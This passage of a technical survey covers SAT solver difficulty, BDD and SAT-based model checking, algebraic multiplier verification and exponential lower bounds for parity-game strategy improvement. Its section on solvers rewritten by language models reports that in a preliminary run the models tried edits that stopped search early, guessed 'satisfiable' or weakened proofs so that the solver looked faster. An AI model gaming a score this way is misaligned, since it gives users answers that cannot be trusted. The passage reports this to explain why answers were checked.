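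| Measurements in the model | Application | Crafted | Agile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Size and community structure | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Size and backdoor | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Size and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Best five measurements for each column | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The rows don't cover exactly the same formulas, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between the columns is much larger. Size alone accounted for 84% of the variation among formulas from one program (the Agile set), but 3% among application formulas from many sources. Anyone who studied only the Agile set would have concluded that solving time is highly predictable. That set also made up 70% of the collection, so an analysis of the whole collection would mostly have described the Agile formulas.

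Even the best model for application formulas left most of the variation unexplained, and it covered only 420 of the 1,238. The researchers' method of measuring a backdoor requires solving the formula first, which rules out formulas that nobody can solve. Some of the other measurements often take longer to compute than the solver takes to run. A user with a new formula can't readily use these measurements to predict whether a solver will finish.

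### Communities of variables

Community structure is easier to measure. Draw a graph with a point for each variable and a link between any two variables that occur together in a clause. If the graph splits into groups with many links inside and few between, it has good community structure. The usual measure is modularity:

$$Q = \max_{\text{partitions}} \sum_{C}\left(e_C - d_C^2\right)$$

For each group $C$, $e_C$ is the share of all links that lie inside the group, and $d_C$ is the group's share of all link ends. The term $d_C^2$ is the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance. A graph of $c$ equal groups with no links between them has $Q = 1 - 1/c$.

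The idea is plausible because engineers build systems from modules. In *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016), Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues found that most industrial formulas have high modularity and random ones have very little. In the collection of Zulkoski and colleagues, average modularity was 0.75 for application formulas and 0.14 for random ones. But Ansótegui and colleagues also found that learnt clauses usually connect variables from different communities, so the solver tends to destroy the original structure as it works. This suggests that solvers don't simply deal with one community at a time.

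Mull and colleagues then proved that high modularity doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy. Their proof starts with any formula, however hard, and adds a new variable $x$ with the clause ($x$ or $y$ or $z$) for every pair of old variables $y$ and $z$. Setting $x$ to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly if it had one before. The new clauses also link every variable to every other. The proof then joins 100 copies of this formula, each with different variable names, into one formula. The result has modularity of at least 0.99 and is satisfiable exactly if the original was. A fast method for highly modular formulas could therefore solve any formula quickly.

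Such a construction is artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied typical formulas from a generator designed to imitate industrial ones. The generator divides $n$ variables into $c$ equal communities. With probability $p$, it draws a clause from within one community, and otherwise it draws one whose variables all come from different communities. The expected modularity is at least $p - 1/c$. They proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than $n^{1/10}$ and the number of clauses grows no faster than $n$, unsatisfiable formulas from the generator almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

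Their proof shows that these modular formulas have the same distribution as certain random selections of clauses from a larger, unstructured random formula. Unstructured random formulas have long resolution proofs because they are sparse, meaning that small sets of variables contain few complete clauses. Removing clauses can't make a formula less sparse, so the modular formulas also have long resolution proofs.

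The condition on the number of communities is restrictive. For ten million variables, $n^{1/10}$ is about 5, and industrial formulas may well have more communities than that. Mull and colleagues therefore ran the solver MiniSat on formulas with more communities, and its running time still grew exponentially with community size. Total size had far less effect. With about 270 variables per community, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000. The theorem can't hold when communities are very small, because one of them is then likely to contain a contradiction with a short proof.

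Modularity might also help a great deal without removing the blow-up in running time. Mull and colleagues suggest that it could reduce a running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ to $2^{\sqrt[4]{n}}$. For 10,000 variables, that would cut about $10^{30}$ steps to about a thousand. They leave open whether CDCL avoids exponential growth on industrial formulas or whether the growth begins at sizes that people seldom reach. Competition results can't settle this, because a collection of separate files isn't an instance family. Mull and colleagues propose experiments on industrial formulas that researchers can enlarge step by step.

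### Communities within communities

A community can contain smaller communities, as a processor contains units made of smaller circuits. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) split each formula's graph into communities and kept splitting those until no split increased the modularity. They measured 49 features of the resulting hierarchy, such as the size of the smallest communities and the number of links between communities at each level.

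With these features, a statistical model sorted formulas into five classes with over 99% accuracy. Another model accounted for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time. The figure was 94% for Agile formulas alone, 74% for verification formulas and 48% for formulas from cryptography. These results are much better than those of Zulkoski and colleagues, although the two teams used different formulas and kinds of models.

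The 83% also comes from a selected group of formulas. Before fitting the model, Li and colleagues removed those that timed out at 5,000 seconds and those that took almost no time, which left 1,880 of 10,869. The model can therefore tell slower formulas from faster ones among those the solver finishes, but it wasn't trained to recognise the ones that time out, which somebody with a safety deadline would most want to identify.

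Li and colleagues also generated formulas and changed one feature at a time. Increasing the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000 seconds. Adding a fifth level to the hierarchy raised it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000 seconds, though an extra level also makes the whole formula larger. A formula whose smallest communities had 20 variables would not look unusual to a user, so this kind of slowdown can go unnoticed in a benchmark set whose designers all happen to build small modules.

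The usual way to prove that a formula needs long resolution proofs is to find an expander in it, a graph in which every part has many links to the rest. Li and colleagues proved that a formula can't contain a large expander if the number of links between communities stays small enough at every level and the hierarchy isn't too deep. They could not prove an upper limit on proof length or search time. By embedding a small, sparse expander, they also constructed formulas that have good hierarchical structure but need resolution proofs whose length grows faster than any polynomial. Like plain modularity, hierarchical structure therefore doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy to solve, though it comes closer.

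### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 changed the theory of worst-case SAT. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm behind the refutation on 16 October with no human input, and that the algorithm counts all satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding one.

Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, compares the result with a method from 1985 that solves 3-SAT in about $1.618^n$ steps, or $2^{0.69n}$. Improvements of this kind lower the number in front of $n$ but leave it above zero. Cook also quotes a simplified version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali, which gives, for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, an algorithm that takes at most

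$$C_\varepsilon\,(n+m+1)^{c_\varepsilon}\,2^{\varepsilon n}$$

steps for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. The number in front of $n$ can now be as small as anyone likes. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 222 variables, the last factor is less than 5. But $C_\varepsilon$ and $c_\varepsilon$ depend on $\varepsilon$, and they can be enormous.

Many theorems state that a problem needs a certain amount of time unless the hypothesis is false. These theorems are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to believe that the problems are hard. The same is true of theorems that assume the stronger version of the hypothesis. The problems may still be just as hard, but showing this would take another argument. The new algorithms don't change what NP-completeness means, since they still take more than polynomial time.

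Haken's theorem and the other lower bounds for resolution do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold. For some families of formulas, resolution proofs must have at least $2^{cn}$ steps for a fixed $c > 0$, while the new algorithm takes less time than any such bound once $n is large enough. On large enough formulas of this kind, the new algorithm must therefore be faster than CDCL and every other solver confined to resolution, just as counting is faster on the pigeonhole formulas.

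"Large enough" is far beyond any practical use, since Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method is exhaustive search on every input that a computer can store. On the unsolved formula from 2017, it would try up to $2^{222}$ assignments, or about $7 \times 10^{66}$. Szeider also checked the formal statement that OpenAI had verified by computer and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker time bound.

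### Solvers rewritten by language models

By 2025, language models had begun to improve practical solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which one Claude model plans changes to a solver and another writes the code. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, it ran a new version on that competition's 400 formulas, which took about an hour on 800 computing nodes, and used the results to plan the next version.

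After 70 cycles, the researchers tested the resulting solvers on the formulas of the 2025 competition, which the process had not used. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The new solvers were therefore not just fitted to the 2024 files. But the 2025 formulas came from the same annual competition, whose organisers collect similar kinds of problems each year, so the test shows little about formulas from a new source.

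The choice of score also influenced what the models improved. While the main feedback was the number of formulas solved, the new versions got better mostly at unsatisfiable formulas. When the researchers added PAR-2, which also rewards speed, the gains shifted toward satisfiable ones. This is the wrong direction for safety checking, because a safe system gives an unsatisfiable formula.

It is also easy to make a solver look faster than it is if nobody checks its answers. In a preliminary run without a fixed set of rules, the models tried edits that stopped the search early and guessed that the formula was satisfiable, and others that weakened the proofs. Seven of the 20 cycles failed, and eight more produced much worse solvers. In the main run, every version had to support "satisfiable" with a solution and "unsatisfiable" with a proof that a separate program could check. The system discarded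 four versions that failed these or similar tests.

SATLUTION was designed to produce a good general solver, whereas AutoModSAT uses a language model to fit a solver to one kind of problem at a time (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*). It rewrites a few of the solver's functions, such as those that control when to restart and which variable to try next. For each of 11 sets of formulas, it tried 50 rounds of changes and kept those that helped.

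On 20 formulas about register allocation, the assignment of a program's variables to processor registers, the original solver solved about six and the version rewritten by AutoModSAT solved 18. Kissat, a leading solver written by people, solved four, or eight after automatic tuning of its settings. But AutoModSAT had chosen its changes by their results on these same 20 formulas. When Sun and colleagues tested rewritten solvers on unseen formulas from five kinds of problems, the solvers remained competitive. Register allocation was not among the five, so over-fitting could explain more of the gain there.

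Sun and colleagues tried the rewritten functions on other kinds of problems and found that very few still helped, which they consider natural because they had set out to build specialised solvers. The main exception was a version developed on formulas about round trips through graphs, which did well on several other sets.

The performance of solvers written by people also depends on where the formulas come from. On one set of number puzzles, Kissat's average penalised time was 2,230 seconds with its default settings. Turning off one standard simplification step reduced it to 496 seconds. That step is on by default because it usually helps, and nobody could have known from Kissat's competition results that it made the solver more than four times slower on these puzzles.

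## Symbolic model checking: from pipelines to multipliers and avionics

A circuit or a control program runs step by step, and its designers want to know whether any run, however long, can reach a bad state. A model checker is a program that answers such questions. Around 1990, researchers began to store the states in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs whose size depends much more on the structure of a system than on the number of its states. Model checkers could then handle simple processor pipelines with more than $10^{29}$ states, but the graphs for a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers were still too large.

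### How a graph can store a set of states

A state of a circuit is the contents of all its memory bits at one moment. The simplest way to check a circuit is to list the states it can start in, add every state it can reach from them in one step, and repeat until no new states appear. If the finished list contains no bad state, the circuit is safe. But each extra memory bit can double the length of the list, which researchers call the state explosion problem. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) puts the limit of such methods at $10^8$ reachable states, which a circuit with only 27 memory bits can exceed.

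A BDD describes the whole set at once as a graph. Each node tests one bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. To find out whether a state belongs to the set, a program starts at the top, follows the branches that match the state's bits, and reads "yes" or "no" at the bottom. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, added the rule that every path must test the bits in the same order. A program can then shrink the graph by merging identical parts and removing any node whose two branches lead to the same place.

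For a given order, every set has exactly one fully reduced graph, so two sets are equal exactly when their graphs match. Combining two sets takes time at most roughly proportional to the product of their graph sizes. In symbolic model checking, a model checker uses such operations to compute all the one-step successors of a set without listing individual states, and it can easily detect when the set has stopped growing.

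The number of states in a set is a poor predictor of the size of its BDD. For example, the set of all possible settings of 67 switches has more than $10^{20}$ members, but its BDD is a single node labelled "true".

### The order of the variables

Suppose a circuit has two $n$-bit registers, $a$ and $b$, and we want the BDD for all states in which they hold the same number. One variable order alternates between the registers ($a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$ and so on). The graph then has one node for $a_1$ and two for $b_1$, one for each value of $a_1$. If $b_1$ differs from $a_1$, the path goes straight to "no". If they agree, both paths lead to the same node for $a_2$, since the value of the first bit no longer matters. Each bit position takes three nodes, and the "yes" and "no" nodes at the bottom bring the total to $3n+2$.

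The other obvious order tests all of $a$ before any of $b$. The graph must then distinguish all $2^n$ values of $a$ before testing $b_1$, so its upper half is a complete tree with $2^n-1$ nodes. The lower half has $2^n$ nodes for $b_1$, $2^{n-1}$ for $b_2$, and so on down to 2 for $b_n$. With the two answer nodes, the total is $3\cdot 2^n-1$.

| Bits per register | Alternating order (nodes) | Separate order (nodes) |
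| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 8 | 26 | 767 |
| 16 | 50 | 196,607 |
| 32 | 98 | 12,884,901,887 |

Bryant explains the difference by imagining a machine that reads the bits one at a time and must give the right answer at the end. If the machine has to store $m$ bits of information about what it has read at some point, the graph needs at least $2^m$ different nodes at that point. In the alternating order the machine stores at most one bit, while in the separate order it has to store all of $a$.

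Finding the best order is very hard, but Bryant found that people who understand a circuit can usually choose a good one. He tested this on arithmetic logic units (ALUs), the parts of a processor that add numbers and perform logical operations on them. The 64-bit version has $2.2\times10^{40}$ possible inputs. His program proved that it matched its specification in 96 minutes, on a computer that executed about a million instructions per second, and the largest graph had only 2,897 nodes. He used the first order he tried, which began with the control inputs and then alternated between the two data words. With the data words one after the other, the graphs grew exponentially.

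### Pipelines with $10^{29}$ states

Burch and colleagues applied BDDs to circuits with memory. "Symbolic Model Checking: $10^{20}$ States and Beyond" reports their experiments on simple pipelines, which work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. The first stage reads two numbers from a set of four registers, the second sends them through an ALU, and the third writes the result back. A bypass lets the next instruction use a result before it reaches its register. The ALU could add, compute an exclusive-or (which compares two words bit by bit), or do both, and the registers were 1 to 12 bits wide.

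The property was that every instruction puts the right result into the right register three clock cycles later and leaves the other registers unchanged. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline had about $1.5\times10^{29}$ reachable states, but the BDD describing its possible steps grew only linearly with register width, and the checking time grew polynomially. For the 8-bit exclusive-or pipeline, this BDD had 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation.

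The growth was linear because very little information passes between bit positions. Burch and colleagues grouped the variables by bit position, in order. Exclusive-or treats each position separately, and addition passes one carry bit to the next. Only the control bits also cross between groups, and their number doesn't depend on the width. In Bryant's terms, the machine that reads the bits has to store the same small amount of information after each position, so each position adds about the same number of nodes. The number of states grows much faster, because each extra bit of width adds a bit to each of the four registers, which alone can multiply the number of states by 16.

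The circuits therefore suited the method very well, as Burch and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that if the ALU could multiply or perform a barrel shift, the BDD "would quickly become unmanageable". A barrel shifter moves a word sideways by any number of places. To describe a shift by 16 places, the BDD has to store 16 bits before it reaches the positions they move to, which means $2^{16}=65{,}536$ combinations. Another order of variables might suit that shift but would be bad for others.

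They also wrote that BDDs don't improve the worst case, that the method's value is only heuristic, and that more work was needed to find out which systems it handles efficiently. The experiments support the claim that a model checker can handle circuits in which a constant amount of information passes between bit positions, even if they have $10^{29}$ states. This is narrower than what a reader could easily have concluded from the title alone, that a model checker can now handle any system with $10^{20}$ states.

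### Why multiplication defeats every order

Bryant had already warned about multipliers in 1986. For words of up to 8 bits, no multiplier output needed more than 5,000 nodes in any order he tried. For words of more than 10 bits, some outputs needed over 100,000, which was impractical at the time. The bits of two $n$-bit words can be ordered in $(2n)!$ ways, too many to test, so he proved that for every order, at least one output bit needs at least $2^{n/8}$ nodes.

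His proof uses multiplication by a power of two, which just shifts the other number. It goes as follows:

1. Cut the order in the middle. At least half the bits of one factor, the "data", come before the cut, and at least half the bits of the other, the "control", come after it.
2. This gives at least $n^2/4$ pairs of an early data bit and a late control bit. If a control bit is the only 1 in its number, it moves its data bit to one particular output position.
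3. There are only $2n-1$ such positions, so some output receives at least $n/8$ of the pairs, each with a different data bit.
4. At the cut, the graph can't yet know which of these data bits the control will select, so it has to distinguish all $2^{n/8}$ combinations.

For $n=64$ the bound is only 256 nodes, which would be no obstacle at all. Bryant suspected that the truth was far worse. Bollig, in *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams*, surveys what came next. In 1991 Bryant proved the same bound for the middle bit of the product alone, so it doesn't help to give each output its own order. Philipp Woelfel later raised the bound for that bit to

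$$\frac{2^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}}{61}-4.$$

This gives more than 70 million nodes for 64-bit numbers and more than $3\times10^{17}$ for 128-bit numbers. At 16 bytes per node, the 128-bit graph would take up about five million terabytes.

Even the stronger bound doesn't fully explain the difficulties in practice, as Bollig points out, because a computer can store 70 million nodes. Another result gives more than $1.62\times10^{21}$ nodes at 64 bits for one order that researchers consider among the best, but a much better order might exist. In 1998, researchers built a BDD for c6288, a 16-bit multiplier from a well-known set of benchmark circuits. Bollig knew of no one who had built one for a 32-bit multiplier.

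These theorems cover only BDDs with a fixed variable order, so they don't show that multiplication is hard for other methods. Because they apply to the multiplication function itself, redesigning the circuit can't help. Bryant wrote in 1986 that, in his experience, functions without a good order seldom come up in digital design, apart from multiplication. That was good news for designers of control circuits, but multiplication is common in processors and software.

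### A collision avoidance system for aircraft

In the 1990s a group at the University of Washington applied a model checker developed on hardware to the software requirements for TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The requirements fill about 400 pages and describe state machines that send signals to one another. *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) translated a preliminary version of the part about the pilot's own aircraft, roughly 30% of the document, and replaced most of the rest with a state machine that could behave almost arbitrarily. The model had 227 yes/no variables, 134 of them for altitudes and rates of climb.

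A model checker can search forward from the initial states, repeatedly adding successors, or backward from the bad states, repeatedly adding predecessors. Either search can determine whether a bad state is reachable. Forward search usually worked better on hardware, and another team had reported large speedups from it on their hardware benchmarks. On TCAS II, the BDDs in a backward search had between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of nodes, but those in a forward search could be 100 or more times larger, and the checker couldn't compute the set of reachable states.

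Chan and colleagues believe the cause is the facts that a forward search has to track. If a component sends a signal only when some condition holds, the component's state just after the signal shows whether the condition was true, and the BDD for the reachable states has to include this connection. In a typical circuit, such a connection involves a few neighbouring variables, but in TCAS II some conditions took up several pages, compared altitudes arithmetically and referred to distant parts of the system. A backward search ignores these connections because it also considers states that the system can never reach.

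The checker's creators had designed it to search forward for a counterexample after disproving a property. This didn't matter on hardware, but for TCAS II the search could take hours after a few minutes of checking. A colleague changed the checker to reuse the sets from the backward search, and counterexamples then took seconds.

But backward search wastes effort on states that can never occur. In TCAS II, most signals can never occur at the same time, and when the group added this constraint to the checker, time and memory generally fell by a factor of about ten. At first, the checks for two of the six properties they tested had not finished within an hour. With all their improvements, each check took less than half a minute, and the model violated all six properties.

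The group also kept an early version of the model that contained a translation mistake. Checking it took about ten times as long, and a heuristic that had helped on the correct version did badly. Chan and colleagues remark that faulty systems often have larger BDDs than the corrected versions, because bugs tend to make behaviour less regular. Judging a checker by its speed on finished designs can therefore mislead, because the designs that most need checking may take longer to check.

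A longer paper, *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 2001), added a model of the Boeing 777's electrical power system. The model, which Boeing had built for research, had 101 variables, fewer than half as many as TCAS II, and about $10^{27}$ states compared with $10^{65}$. Yet at first the checker could not settle even trivial properties within hours.

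In the TCAS II model, a component signals that it has finished whether or not its state has changed, whereas in the Boeing model it signals only if its state has changed. The number of small steps in one response therefore varies in the Boeing model. To test the effect, the researchers built chains of up to 20 components in both styles, which behaved identically whenever the system was at rest. At 20 components, the Boeing style took about ten times as long to check. They then added a counter that makes every response equally long. Although the counter increased the number of variables, states and search steps, it made the checker up to 19 times faster on these chains and made it possible to check the Boeing model.

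The check was worthwhile because it found errors that extensive simulation had missed. In one, a circuit breaker recovered from a failure but did not return to its proper position, which left one generator powering both main circuits. But each success depended on adjustments to the particular system. The evidence on search direction also comes from only two models and one tool. Chan and colleagues doubted that their methods would extend to the rest of TCAS II because it contains multiplication.

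### SAT solvers take over

SAT solvers have since replaced BDDs for many model checking tasks. In bounded model checking, which Armin Biere, Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 1999, the checker writes one formula with a separate copy of the system's variables for each of $k$ steps. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some run reaches a bad state within those steps, and a solution describes that run. The checker doesn't have to store a BDD or choose a variable order for it. The method is good at finding bugs, but an unsatisfiable formula rules out errors only within $k$ steps. Ruling out an error that first appears at step $k+1$ takes a further argument, such as a proof that longer runs reach no new states.

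Aaron Bradley's IC3, published in 2011, can prove that a system is safe for runs of any length. It looks for a set of states that contains every initial state, contains no bad state, and has no transitions leading out of it. IC3 builds this set clause by clause, using many small SAT queries, each about a single step. Because the set may include states that the system can't reach, it can be much simpler to describe than the exact reachable set, whose BDD was the obstacle in TCAS II. The method still runs into trouble if every suitable set needs an enormous number of clauses.

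Both methods depend on SAT solvers, which also perform poorly on multiplication. Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, report that SAT-based methods handle control logic very well but often take exponential time on heavily optimised arithmetic circuits. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) states that a basic law of arithmetic, $(xy)z=x(yz)$, is hard to prove by resolution, the kind of reasoning that CDCL solvers use.

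### Checking multipliers with algebra

Algebra can avoid both obstacles because it can treat a row of bits as a number. The checker writes each gate as a polynomial whose variables are 0 or 1. For example, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and the exclusive-or of $x$ and $y$ becomes $x+y-2xy$. The checker then writes an expression for the circuit's output number minus the correct product. Working back toward the inputs, it replaces each gate's output with that gate's polynomial. The circuit is correct if and only if all the terms cancel.

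For a multiplier with two-bit inputs and output bits $p_3, p_2, p_1, p_0$, the difference is

$$8p_3+4p_2+2p_1+p_0-(2a_1+a_0)(2b_1+b_0).$$

The circuit contains two half adders. A half adder takes two bits $x$ and $y$ and outputs a sum bit $s=x+y-2xy$ and a carry bit $c=xy$, so that $2c+s=x+y$. The first half adder takes $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$ and outputs $p_1$ and a carry $c$. The second takes $a_1b_1$ and $c$ and outputs $p_2$ and $p_3$. The checker can therefore replace $8p_3+4p_2$ by $4a_1b_1+4c$, and then $4c+2p_1$ by $2a_1b_0+2a_0b_1$. Since $p_0=a_0b_0$, the result is $4a_1b_1+2a_1b_0+2a_0b_1+a_0b_0$, which is the correct product, so the difference is zero.

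The polynomial stayed small because the checker had identified which gates formed a half adder. If it replaces gates in an unsuitable order, terms that would soon have cancelled remain and are multiplied with others. Many of these terms are always zero. For example, a half adder's sum $s$ and carry $c$ are never both 1, so the checker can delete any term that contains $cs$, but only if it has identified the half adder.

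*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects real designs. The checker AMulet2 handles plain multipliers, in which the adders are easy to find. Chip designers, however, run their circuits through synthesis programs that rearrange and share gates to save space and time, which obscures the adders. On these optimised multipliers the intermediate polynomials still blow up in size, although the circuits compute the same function. Whether the checker succeeds therefore depends on how the gates are arranged, whereas with BDDs the function itself was the problem. Results on a benchmark set of plain multipliers would show little about how the checker performs on the circuits that manufacturers build.

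Several tools try to recover the lost structure by searching for adders in the optimised circuit, but aggressive optimisation can leave too few to find. ReVEAL instead trains a neural network to predict the original design from the circuit's overall pattern of connections. It then takes a plain multiplier of that design from a library that AMulet2 has already verified, and uses a SAT solver to prove that the two circuits are equivalent. A wrong prediction may waste time, but it can't cause a faulty multiplier to be declared correct, because the equivalence proof doesn't rely on the prediction. Chen and colleagues report that ReVEAL was 4.9 times faster than the best purely algebraic tools, using about a twentieth of the memory, and 13.4 times faster than tools that combine algebra with SAT.

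ReVEAL may also suit its test circuits better than others. It chooses among two ways of forming the partial products, five ways of adding them up and nine kinds of final adder, for a total of 90 combinations. Its developers experimented on their own data set, with words of 32 to 256 bits, to choose how much of the circuit to give the network. A new kind of multiplier would match no template, so the SAT solver would have to compare two quite different designs.

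Arisca, published in July 2026, addresses the same problem with adjustable settings. Li, Li and Xu argue that no single heuristic can suit all arithmetic circuits, because engineers can build the same function in very different ways. Many leading tools are also closed programs that accept only multipliers with two inputs of equal length, so outsiders cannot adapt them or test them on other circuits. Arisca lets users choose how it searches for adders and in what order it replaces gates, and one version combines several techniques automatically. It also accepts circuits that combine additions and multiplications in any way, such as units that compute sums of products. Its developers report that it matches or outperforms the best existing tools on a wide range of multipliers and on other practical circuits.

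Even when the polynomials stay short, their coefficients can be very large. The top output bit of a 64-bit multiplier has the coefficient $2^{127}$, which doesn't fit into a processor's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. *Avoiding Big Integers* (2026) presents a method that does the algebra modulo several smaller numbers in parallel. Another problem is trusting the answer when a verification uses both an algebraic checker and a SAT solver, because they produce different kinds of certificates. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) combines the two in the proof checker Lean, so that one proof can cover the whole circuit.

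## Parity games: an algorithm with no known bad inputs until 2009

Bryant warned about multipliers in the same paper that introduced his method, but strategy improvement, a method for solving parity games, had no known family of bad inputs for its first nine years. In tests it finished after a few rounds, and some researchers hoped that it always would. In 2009, Oliver Friedmann built games on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

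### The rules of a parity game

In a parity game, two players, Even and Odd, move a token along the arrows of a graph. Each position belongs to one of the players and has a whole-number priority. The owner of the current position chooses which arrow the token follows. Every position has at least one arrow leading out, so a play never ends. Even wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and Odd wins if it is odd.

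Here is a game with five positions, named after their priorities. Even owns 1 and 4, and Odd owns 2, 3 and 5.

- From 1, Even can move to 2 or 3.
- From 2, Odd can move to 1 or 4.
- From 3, Odd has to move to 1.
- From 4, Even can move to 2 or 5.
- From 5, the token can only return to 5.

Odd wins from 5 because no other priority occurs in a play that starts there. Even wins from the other four positions by always moving to 2. Odd can then send the token round through 1 or 4, and the largest recurring priority is 2 or 4. A play that starts at 3 passes that position only once, so priority 3 doesn't affect who wins.

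From every position, one player can win with a strategy that always makes the same move at the same position. The players can therefore stop as soon as a position recurs and find the largest priority on the loop. *Lasso Games* (2026) describes this finite version as equivalent to the original. If the priorities before the loop counted too, Odd would win the example from 3, and a known polynomial-time method would solve every such game.

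Parity games matter for safety checking because they can be used to check formulas of the modal mu-calculus, a logic that can express most properties engineers want to check in systems that run step by step. To check a formula, a program builds a game in which each position pairs a state of the system with a part of the formula. Player Even tries to show that the formula holds and chooses the next move at "or" and "some next state", while player Odd chooses at "and" and "every next state". Repetition that may go on forever gets an even priority, repetition that must stop gets an odd one, and outer repetitions get larger priorities than those nested inside them.

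For the property "the light turns green again and again", each step of waiting has priority 1 and each green light has priority 2. If the light can stay red forever, Odd can make 1 the only priority that recurs, and the property fails. In general, the formula holds in a state exactly when Even wins from the matching position. Parity games can also be translated back into formula checking, so a fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other.

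Parity games also looked easier than SAT. A program can quickly check a winning strategy for either player, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. This makes it very unlikely to be NP-complete, and *A Parity Game Tale of Two Counters* (2018) reports a widespread belief that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

### Strategy improvement

Jens Vöge and Marcin Jurdziński published their version of strategy improvement in 2000. It works like this:

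1. Choose any strategy for Even, with one fixed move for each of Even's positions.
2. Work out Odd's best reply. This is easy because only Odd still has choices.
3. Grade every position by the play that now follows from it. The largest priority on the final loop matters most. For Even, a large even priority is best and a large odd one is worst. If two plays tie, compare the larger priorities that they meet on the way. If they still tie, count the steps to the loop's largest priority: Even prefers a long delay if Odd wins the loop and a short one otherwise.
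4. Wherever Even could move to a position with a better grade than the current choice, switch to the best one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there is nothing to switch. Even wins from exactly those positions whose final loop has an even largest priority.

In the example, suppose Even starts with the moves from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 5.

| Round | Even's moves | Odd's reply at 2 | Largest priority on the loop, starting from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Switch |
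| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 3, 4 to 5 | to 4 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 5 | 4 now to 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3, 4 to 2 | to 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 1 now to 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 2, 4 to 2 | to 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | none |

In round 1, both moves from 4 lead to the loop at 5, but the one through 2 takes two more steps, so Even switches to it. This removes Odd's route to 5, even though Even chose the move only because it was longer. The same thing happens at 1 in the next round, and Even then wins from four positions.

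In each round, at least one grade improves and none gets worse, so no strategy comes up twice and the method always ends with the right answer. But if Even has $k$ positions with two moves each, there are $2^k$ strategies, and this argument doesn't rule out that the method tries most of them.

As long as the current strategy isn't optimal, at least one switch to a move from the best strategy is an improvement. A program that knew the best strategy and switched only to its moves would therefore need at most $k$ switches. The actual program doesn't know the best strategy and picks switches by their current grades. Vöge and Jurdziński left open whether this takes polynomial time.

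### A game that counts in binary

Friedmann's *A Super-Polynomial Lower Bound for the Parity Game Strategy Improvement Algorithm* (2009) presents a family of games whose size grows only with the square of a number $n$, while the number of rounds the algorithm takes grows exponentially with $n$. As the algorithm runs, player Even's successive strategies represent the values of an $n$-bit binary counter.

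Each bit is a loop between Even's position $d$ and Odd's position $e$. The bit is 1 when Even closes the loop by moving from $d$ to $e$, and 0 when the loop is open. The largest priority on the loop is even, so Odd would lose by going round a closed loop and has to leave from $e$ by an exit that is good for Even.

The algorithm would finish quickly if it closed all the loops at once. The game prevents this with a row of positions whose grades improve one after another, which *Symmetric Strategy Improvement* (2015) calls a deceleration lane. In each round, most open loops have a new arrow into the lane that looks better than closing the loop, so the algorithm switches to that arrow. Loops for low bits have fewer arrows into the lane, so they run out of new ones first, and the lowest open loop closes before the others.

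Closing this loop changes the grades elsewhere and makes the algorithm reopen all the lower loops. The lane then starts again. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (2011) describes the effect as setting the lowest unset bit and resetting all bits below it, which adds 1 in binary. For example, 011 becomes 100. The algorithm counts through nearly all $2^n$ values this way, and each addition takes several rounds. With 40 bits and a millisecond per round, the run would last more than 35 years.

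In every round, all plays end in the same sink, a position that leads only to itself and has the lowest odd priority, so Odd wins from every position. The rounds change only which priorities the plays pass through on the way to the sink, and the algorithm can't stop until it has finished improving those.

A different rule for choosing switches avoids this trap, but researchers soon built traps for other rules. *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013) uses a counter against a rule that goes through the switches in a fixed cyclic order. *Symmetric Strategy Improvement* improves both players' strategies at the same time, and so avoids the trap in Friedmann's games. Tom van Dijk, Georg Loho and Matthew Maat later found inputs on which that method also takes exponential time.

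### Why random games gave no warning

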